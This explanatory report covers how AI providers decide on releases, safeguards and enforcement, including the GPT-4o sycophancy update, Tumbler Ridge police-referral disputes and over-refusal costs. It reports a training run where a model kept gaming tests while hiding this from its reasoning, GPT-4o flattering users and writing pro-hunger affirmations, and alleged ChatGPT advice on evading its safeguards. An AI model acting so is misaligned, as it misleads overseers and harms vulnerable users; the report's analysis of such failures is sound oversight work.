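Test results and forecasts prevent harm only if somebody acts on them. Suppose a provider asks a new model 3,000 questions about children's medicines and the model gets one dose wrong. The provider could release the model, release it only to hospitals where pharmacists check every answer, repair it and test again, or delay the release to learn more. A manager who wants to launch can find an argument for it after almost any result, so the provider should set the rule for choosing among these options before anyone sees the results.

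Suppose the provider set a limit of one wrong dose per 1,000 answers. The measured rate of one in 3,000 is well below that. But if the true rate were 1.6 per 1,000, a test of this size would still find one error or none about one time in twenty. The model therefore passes if the rule applies to the measured rate, but fails if the provider must show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below the limit. The provider should specify in the rule which standard applies.

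A named person has to apply the rule, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. Testers should have a right to object, and the decision-maker should have to answer their objections, because people who have spent weeks with a model may notice a fault that no test measures. The decision-maker should write down the test result, the objections and the reason for the decision.

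### Who decides at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Large providers have published rules of this kind for the most severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit model evaluator METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. A central element is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without new safeguards. The policies cover dangers such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Providers use their ordinary launch reviews for risks such as a chatbot giving a wrong drug dose or flattering someone in crisis.

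OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could widen existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

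Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff set alert thresholds that should flag a model before it reaches a critical level, so that they have time to prepare.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also tied safeguards to capability levels and committed the company to pause if the safeguards weren't ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a long chapter on Risk Reports, which explain the company's reasoning. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic issues a report every three to six months, and each includes threat models, evidence and reviews of past decisions.

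The companies also differ in who makes the decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but top management makes the final decision. Google requires a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have reduced severe risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve it before general release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report since April 2026, and it approves the choice of reviewers, according to the company's record of changes. Such a review gives the Trust a second opinion on management's reasoning but doesn't give it a veto.

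None of this helps much if the standard is loose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so its promise commits it to little. Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also considers the extra risk from releasing a model to be low if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI also has a clause on responding to competitors, and Anthropic's policy has an appendix on them.

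In August 2026, OpenAI applied its Critical threshold for cybersecurity to a forthcoming model, Astra. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. Early tests did not prove that Astra could do either, but OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out. It therefore isolated its testing environments, set monitors to read Astra's reasoning whenever the model worked as an agent, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new security rules. This is the stricter of the two rules in the dosage example, since the model fails until evidence shows that it is below the threshold. OpenAI published the decision the day after making it,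 but did not publish the scores.

Limited release is the least settled of the options. Google can skip its full assessment when it gives a model to a small number of trusted testers, if its governance staff accept the remaining risk. Its Gemini 4 Argon was available only to selected users on 30 September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for everyone on 13 October. Two weeks with a few customers can reveal faults that tests missed, but a limited release works as a safety check only if the provider has decided beforehand which findings would stop the wider launch.

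### Safeguards and wrongly refused requests

If a test result is bad enough to need a repair, the provider can choose from several safeguards. Most of them also block or worsen some harmless answers.

| Safeguard | What it does | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Changes how the model answers everywhere | The model may learn to refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones |
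| System instructions | Add text that the model reads before each conversation | Broad wording affects unrelated requests |
| Input and output filters | Block a request or an answer | Nurses, novelists and worried parents get refusals meant for others |
| Routing | Sends a sensitive message to a more careful model | The user gets an answer, but not from the model they chose |
| Age checks | Apply stricter rules to people who seem to be children | Some adults lose answers they are entitled to |
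| Access limits | Reserve a risky ability for approved customers | Everyone else with a good reason has to apply or go without |
| Rollback | Restores the previous version | Users lose its improvements, and the old version's needless refusals return |

Safeguards can block many harmless requests. In Pandey and colleagues' test, an Apple model refused to summarise 18 per cent of harmless texts. Rare harms are difficult to filter partly because harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05 per cent of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, or 500 in a million. A filter that caught 90 per cent of these and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of all other messages would flag 450 correctly and about 10,000 by mistake, or about 22 false alarms for each real case. Cutting the false-alarm rate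 to 0.1 per cent would still leave about two for each real case.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged message. If the chatbot refuses to reply, 10,000 people lose an answer, and some of the 450 lose a conversation they needed. If it replies with more care and mentions a helpline, a false alarm does little harm. This is a good argument for routing flagged messages to a different model, which OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced together with parental controls. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that the switch applies to one message at a time and that ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask. Turley was responding to strong reactions from users, so routing has drawbacks even when nobody gets a refusal.

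Before launching a safeguard, providers can measure some of the harm it does to users who aren't at risk. In May 2026 OpenAI added "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise a risk that becomes clear only over time. In its internal tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the summaries and without them. This result is reassuring about ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show how many people, such as crime writers or trainee nurses, the safeguard mistook for someone at risk.

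Access limits avoid that kind of guesswork by checking the customer rather than the message. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists a trusted-access programme called Fairwind among the model's safeguards. Such programmes suit skills that few people need, such as finding flaws in software, but would be useless for questions about painkillers, which anyone might ask.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

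On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations in praise of hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

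OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to its training. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers that are scored on several measures, and it learns to write more like the high-scoring ones. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main measure, which had been limiting sycophancy.

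Before the launch, results from the fixed tests of behaviour generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while the rest kept the old one, and those who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers studying emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for either.

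Managers had to weigh good test results against a few people's unease, and they launched the update. OpenAI later described this as "the wrong call". The results deserved less weight because people tend to rate a model highly when it flatters them. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings to train the update and then used the same kind of rating to judge it, so flattery was likely to improve the A/B test results instead of showing up as a fault.

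By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. The same order makes sense for other failures, because a provider can change instructions within hours while it prepares a slower, more complete repair.

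OpenAI also revised its launch rules. Previously, the tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the company used its measures of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It now promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

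These changes address the cause of the failure, which was that OpenAI had no threshold and gave too little weight to a warning. Managers must now consider a tester's unease, but OpenAI did not promise any tester the power to stop a launch.

### Repairs that lower the score and leave the fault

Retraining a model against a test can remove the sign that the test detects without removing the fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that penalised a model for mentioning in its reasoning that it was taking a shortcut, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), such mentions fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

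A repair for sycophancy could stop a model from complimenting users but leave it endorsing bad plans. A provider should therefore check a repair with prompts and graders that it did not use to make the repair. It should also test for the harmful conduct itself, because training most easily changes the words that usually accompany that conduct.

### ChatGPT users in crisis: the October 2025 figures

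In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis, and of how much a new version of GPT-5 had improved the replies they get. The company retrained the model to meet the standard in its mental-health taxonomies, and more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated replies or advised on the approach. OpenAI measured the result on real traffic, with an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each kind of crisis, and by having psychiatrists and psychologists review over 1,800 replies.

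| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in substandard replies, real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in substandard replies, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies meeting the standard in the automated test | 27% before, 92% after | 77% before, 91% after | 50% before, 97% after |

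Even these small shares represent many people. With the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI had reported in the spring, 0.15 per cent would be 750,000 people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. One person can show signs of more than one problem, so adding up the columns would count some people twice.

Even a small error rate can distort these estimates because the conversations are so rare. If a detector caught every real case but also wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, a true share of 0.05 per cent would appear as 0.15 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases. It also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable with these, which would make it hard to tell whether the problem is growing.

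The improvement is harder to interpret than the prevalence because OpenAI gave neither the starting nor the final rate of substandard replies. A 65 per cent fall could be from 10 per cent of these conversations to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. The automated scores don't supply those rates, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so they don't represent ordinary traffic.

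The three methods also give different estimates of the gain. In the automated test for psychosis and mania, the share of substandard replies fell from 73 to 8 per cent, a drop of 89 per cent. The clinicians found a drop of 39 per cent. Part of the difference may arise because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with the previous GPT-5. But OpenAI also used the same taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance, so the model may partly have learned what the automated grader rewards. The clinicians' figures are the better guide, though the clinicians often disagreed with one another and judged the replies rather than what happened to the people who received them.

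OpenAI also changed its release process as a result. It added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. It built a set of difficult long conversations, where its safeguards had been weaker, and estimated that its latest models responded reliably in more than 95 per cent of them.

### Anthropic's paused releases

Anthropic is now delaying releases, which is the most expensive option for a provider. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower development. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had paused "the general release of new frontier models", pushing back some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers,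 the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Anthropic had found these classifiers "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also held back one model from full use by its own staff while it strengthened its monitoring.

In the same essay, Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. No particular incident prompted the training delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The release pause applies to new models that lack good enough filters, so a failed safeguard test can hold up a launch even when the model itself has passed.

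*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news, though one day's trading is weak evidence about what a long pause would cost. Amodei would like the law to block any developer from deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Stricter filters would immediately catch more misuse of Anthropic's models, but they would also block more legitimate work by security engineers and biologists. A real improvement would catch more misuse without blocking more of that work. To judge whether Anthropic has made one when it resumes general release, an outsider would need to know the share of misuse the filters miss and the share of legitimate requests they block, measured on the same requests before and after.

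## Enforcing usage rules and deciding when to warn the police

A person whose dangerous request is blocked by a filter can still try again. To enforce their rules, providers act on that person's account and, in rare cases, contact the police. Each stage has more serious consequences for the user, from a stranger reading a private conversation to a police visit, so each should require stronger evidence.

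### From automated flag to police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence in ChatGPT:

1. Software scans conversations and behaviour for possible violations. It includes classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files.
2. Trained staff read the flagged passage together with the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behaviour. They dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer study.
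3. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones.
4. The user can appeal, and staff check the decision.
5. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

Until recently, there were few steps between refusing a request and banning the user. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises an announcement of 30 October that adds some milder than a ban. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's already get an alert if OpenAI closes the teenager's account for violence.

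Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, threats to others went to reviewers who could call the police, while signs of suicidal thinking led to offers of help, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*.

Appeals matter most to people whose work or life involves violence, such as crime novelists and survivors of abuse. For an appeal to be useful, the company should tell the user which rule it applied and assign a reviewer who did not make the original decision. A successful appeal can restore an account but can't undo a police visit, and a user may not know about a referral until the police arrive. The share of appeals that succeed is not a reliable measure of how many bans are wrong, since many wrongly banned people will switch to another chatbot instead of appealing.

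When a user reaches the model through a deployer, the provider may see only the deployer's account. If one customer of an appliance shop uses the shop's assistant for fraud, banning the shop would punish everyone else, so the provider has to ask the shop to suspend that customer.

### What enforcement figures count

OpenAI publishes how often governments ask it for users' data. The latest figures below come from its *Trust & transparency* page, and the others come from its reports for late 2024 and late 2025.

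| Government requests | July–Dec 2024 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For data other than content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| For content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests it received from the authorities, but only one of their ten emergency requests. OpenAI says it also made more than 200 referrals to the police on its own initiative between July and September 2026, the only figure it has given for such referrals. It did not say where they were, how many involved a real threat, or how many it had made before then. It has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027.

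By comparison, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. American law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it. OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or image, so the number of reports isn't the number of offenders.

Threat reports, which describe selected investigations, give even less idea of scale. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes OpenAI's February 2026 announcement of bans on romance scammers, influence operations and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since 2024, but a network may be a few accounts or many.

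The headline figures on OpenAI's transparency page do not include banned accounts, but a total would not show how much misuse remains. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts in one half-year and 20,000 in the next. Detection could have improved from 25 to 50 per cent while the number of abusive accounts stayed at 40,000, in which case the number left after bans fell from 30,000 to 20,000. Alternatively, abuse could have doubled while detection stayed at 25 per cent, in which case the number left rose from 30,000 to 60,000. A ban count also includes accounts banned by mistake, and can include several accounts from one determined person.

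### Finding 100 people among 100 million

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning violence. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 90 planners and about 100,000 other people. Only about one in 1,100 flagged users would be planning violence.

The filter is reasonably good. Its flag multiplies the odds that someone is a planner by 900 (0.9 ÷ 0.001), but those odds start at one in a million, so they rise to only about 1 in 1,100.

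For half of police referrals to be right, human review must raise the odds that a flagged person is a planner by another factor of about 1,100. If reviewers recognised 80 per cent of the 90 flagged planners, they would refer 72 of them, so they could refer only 72 of the 100,000 harmless people, an error rate of about 0.07 per cent. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI disagreed with one another far more often than that. Grading replies is a different task from judging whether a stranger is dangerous, but it isn't obviously harder.

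Reviewing flags also takes a lot of time. At ten minutes each, 100,000 flags take about 16,700 hours. Ten full-time reviewers could do that in a year, but if the same number came in every week, the provider would need more than 400.

A provider that wants to miss fewer planners can either lower the reviewers' standard for referral or make the filter more sensitive. In this table, strict reviewers refer 80 per cent of the planners they see and 0.1 per cent of the other users, while looser reviewers refer 95 per cent and 1 per cent. The more sensitive filter catches 99 per cent of planners and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other users.

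| | Harmless people whose chats staff read | Planners referred | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter, strict reviewers | 100,000 | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| Original filter, looser reviewers | 100,000 | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |
| More sensitive filter, strict reviewers | 1,000,000 | 79 | 1,000 | 7% |

Loosening the reviewers' standard finds about 14 more planners and refers 900 more harmless people to the police. Loosening the filter finds only seven more planners, leads to the same number of needless referrals, and means staff read the conversations of another 900,000 people. Those conversations may include medical details, confessions and the names of relatives who never used the chatbot. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, which reduces the risk of a leak, but the reading is still an intrusion. A needless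 police visit can frighten a family, damage someone's reputation or, if armed officers expect a gunman, lead to injury.

These rates are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse. The calculation optimistically assumes that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, but both might wrongly flag a realistic short story. It also leaves out planners who reveal nothing to the chatbot, whom no threshold will catch.

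### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. Dozens of other people were injured.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it for violations and possible referral to the police. They banned it but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for referral at the time, so the company did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar then used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only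 after her name became public.

Much of the rest is disputed. The evidence comes partly from journalists and partly from court filings, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 without telling the police | OpenAI | Admitted |
| Staff debated calling the police | *The Wall Street Journal* | Press report |
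| Reviewers recommended a referral, and leaders refused | British Columbia's lawsuit | Allegation, untested in court |
| ChatGPT told her how to get round its safeguards and helped her improve a 3D-printed ammunition device | *Mother Jones*, partly from unnamed sources | Press report; OpenAI says plaintiffs quote the chats selectively |
| ChatGPT refused her prompts over 1,800 times and recommended professional help over 500 times | OpenAI's court filing | The company's own count |
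| One call to the police could have prevented the attack | British Columbia's lawsuit | Allegation that may be impossible to prove |

The claim that leaders overruled their staff matters because it affects where the fault lay. If the reviewers judged that the case did not meet the threshold for referral, the fault lay in the threshold or in how they applied it. If they recommended a referral and managers refused, trained staff had recognised the danger but the company had given the final decision to someone else. The newspaper reported an internal debate, which is consistent with either account. The original case notes would probably show which is correct.

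OpenAI's figure of 1,800 refusals is evidence that the safeguards often worked, but nobody can work out how often they failed without knowing how many harmful requests ChatGPT answered. The figure is also evidence that one person kept asking for things the model would not give her, a pattern that a monitoring system could look for even when each refusal succeeds.

Lawyers for the victims also allege that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about the newer version, wrote that she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90 per cent. The updates came after the June ban, so OpenAI kept serving her for months after it had decided to exclude her.

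The threshold was also flawed because it required an attack to be imminent. In June 2025 the attack may well not have been imminent, since it came eight months later. Such a rule works for someone who writes that they are leaving for the school now, but not for someone whose interest in killing persists for months. The reviewers would have needed to know when she meant to act, which she might not have known herself.

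### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria "several months ago" with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers can now refer an account to police even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in the automated systems.

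The letter doesn't mention a review of earlier bans when the criteria changed. A provider that loosens its threshold should apply the new one to recent cases, because some of the banned users may still be dangerous and staff have already done most of the reading.

In the spring Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The October announcement added limits on what ChatGPT will tell anyone about past mass attacks. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also cut the practical weapons information available to under-18s. Both measures may make attacks harder to plan, while also keeping some information from historians and from teenagers with innocent questions.

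### The lawsuits

Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in California. In September 2026, staff and former students filed 30 more (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The victims and families accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack.

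The province announced its own suit on 21 September. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, told reporters that OpenAI had refused to give the government the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). She defended suing in California by saying that OpenAI made its decision there. OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia, where many witnesses and records are. It argues that the shooting also involves local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools.

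OpenAI also tried to keep the chat logs secret. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused a blanket seal and allowed only narrow redactions, for example of instructions for making weapons. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation and privacy law, but the judge noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ruling gives outsiders evidence not selected by OpenAI, although the parties still have to settle what happens to the complete logs.

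Four days later, an unredacted version of OpenAI's motion to dismiss the suits became public. The company had filed the motion weeks earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI mainly argues that the law did not require it to tell the police anything.

### From therapists to chatbots

American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. California's Supreme Court made an exception in 1976, in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, a student, had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly held Poddar and then released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her.

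The court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, the therapist may have to warn the victim, tell the police or take other steps. The duty comes from the special relationship between therapist and patient.

Later law narrowed the duty. In 1980 the same court found that a county had no duty to warn when a young offender it released had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood. Under a California statute, therapists can now be liable for failing to protect someone only when a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states have their own rules, and in 1999 the Supreme Court of Texas declined to adopt the duty.

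OpenAI says it has no "special duty to warn", which would require both a therapist's relationship with the user and an identifiable victim. Its point about the relationship is fairly strong. A therapist examines a patient, can ask what a remark meant and has professional standards for judging danger. A chatbot company may not know a user's real name. A therapist's warning is also less likely to be a false alarm, because someone who makes a threat in treatment is far more likely to be dangerous than a chatbot user flagged by software.

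But the comparison has some merit. People confide in ChatGPT, and OpenAI employs staff to judge whether users are dangerous, consults mental-health experts about difficult cases and can end a user's access. By June 2025 its employees had read Van Rootselaar's conversations and considered whether to call the police, so the company was doing more than passively carrying messages. Courts have also found special relationships outside therapy. In 2018 California's Supreme Court ruled that universities have a duty to protect students from foreseeable violence in class, although that duty came from the university's relationship with the victim.

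The lack of a named victim may be the harder obstacle for the families. If Van Rootselaar never mentioned a particular school or person, the 1980 case favours OpenAI. OpenAI could still have called the police, who don't need a victim's name to visit someone who describes shootings. The legal test was designed for warning individuals, so it is poorly suited to mass attacks.

The claim that ChatGPT helped with weapons concerns what the company's own product did, so it falls under ordinary negligence law and doesn't depend on a duty to warn.

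### The Florida State University case

In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has responded that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment's protection of free speech as a defense (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

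In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI's staff had reviewed the account, so it is harder for the company to argue that it could not have known of the danger. It has to rely more on the argument that knowledge alone created no duty to warn. If courts accept both arguments, a provider would owe no warning whether or not it had noticed the danger. If courts impose a duty only on providers that noticed, companies will have a reason to look less carefully. A better rule would also cover dangers a provider would have noticed with reasonable monitoring, though someone would have to define how much monitoring of private conversations is reasonable.

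### Should providers report more?

The best argument for wider reporting is that a provider may be the only one who has seen the danger. Calling the police takes little effort, and they can combine the warning with things the provider can't know, such as earlier complaints or access to guns. OpenAI's own lawyers point to the roles of local police, doctors and firearms regulators in the Tumbler Ridge case, but those bodies can't act on warnings they don't receive. Privacy law is not much of an obstacle in an emergency, because the US Stored Communications Act lets the companies it covers voluntarily give messages to the authorities when someone's life is in danger. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

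The arithmetic favors opponents of warning the police, who also worry about how users will respond. William Clark, a dissenting judge in *Tarasoff*, warned that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment, which could lead to more violence. Fear of being reported may likewise stop people from telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, when they might have accepted its advice to get help. Users can also move to a provider that monitors them less or to a downloaded model that nobody monitors. Some live in countries where a police report about a political argument could put them in prison. A warning may also achieve nothing, as when the campus police released Poddar.

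The base-rate argument is strongest against sending automated flags to the police, or against lowering the filter's threshold so that staff read a million more people's chats. It is much weaker once trained reviewers have read a conversation, found it serious enough for a ban and started debating a referral. Few users reach that stage, and most of the extra intrusion has already happened. In these cases a provider should drop the strict requirement that harm be imminent, get an outside expert's opinion within a day or so, and refer the case if a credible danger remains. If the evidence is too weak for a referral, the provider can keep looking for new accounts the user opens and, if the user is a teenager, alert a parent.

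Whether OpenAI's more flexible criteria achieve this depends on what happened after those 200 referrals. The company should ask the police whether each one involved a real threat, and publish the totals with the number of users it banned for violence but did not report. The threshold is too low if nearly all the referrals turn out to be harmless, and too high if people whom OpenAI banned but didn't report keep appearing in police files.

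## Measuring whether harm to people has fallen

OpenAI can report how many users it referred to the police and how far substandard replies to people in crisis have fallen. Neither figure shows whether fewer people are getting hurt, because that depends on what people do after they read a reply, which a provider usually can't see.

### Work, behaviour, exposure and injury

A trust and safety programme can collect four kinds of figures. For a model that sometimes gives wrong medicine doses, they would be:

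| Measure | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Work done | Conversations reviewed, accounts banned | It rises when misuse rises |
| Model behaviour | Share of dosage answers that are wrong | It ignores how many people ask |
| Exposure | Number of people who received a wrong dose | It ignores who noticed the error |
| Injury | Number of people who fell ill | Few cases come to light, and the model may not be the cause |

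Providers publish the first two most often because they can count them internally. One measure can also improve while another stays the same or worsens. If the provider fixes many trivial errors but leaves the tenfold overdoses, the error rate improves but about as many children still go to hospital.

Data on harm from deliberate misuse are also scarce. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited.

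### How a lower rate can go with more harm

The total number of bad replies falls only if the rate of bad replies falls by a larger factor than use grows. Suppose a model gives 2 bad replies per 10,000 and people receive a billion replies a month, which makes 200,000 bad replies a month. A year later the provider has halved the rate, but people now receive three billion replies a month, so the monthly total has risen to 300,000.

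The rate is the better measure of the engineers' work, but the total matters to hospitals. A provider should publish both, along with the number of people affected. The 300,000 bad replies could reach 300,000 people once, or 3,000 people a hundred times each. If the harm builds up with repetition, as a delusion does, the smaller group may be in more danger.

### What conversation logs can show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team's software gave them summaries so they did not have to read users' messages.

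In total, 0.076 per cent of conversations were rated as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because the model had confirmed a delusion about a government plot. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 and 300,000 conversations respectively.

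These figures measure exposure, but the researchers also searched for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the model had drafted. They found such signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report how its advice turned out, and someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to express regret. The ratings are also imprecise. Over 95 per cent of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

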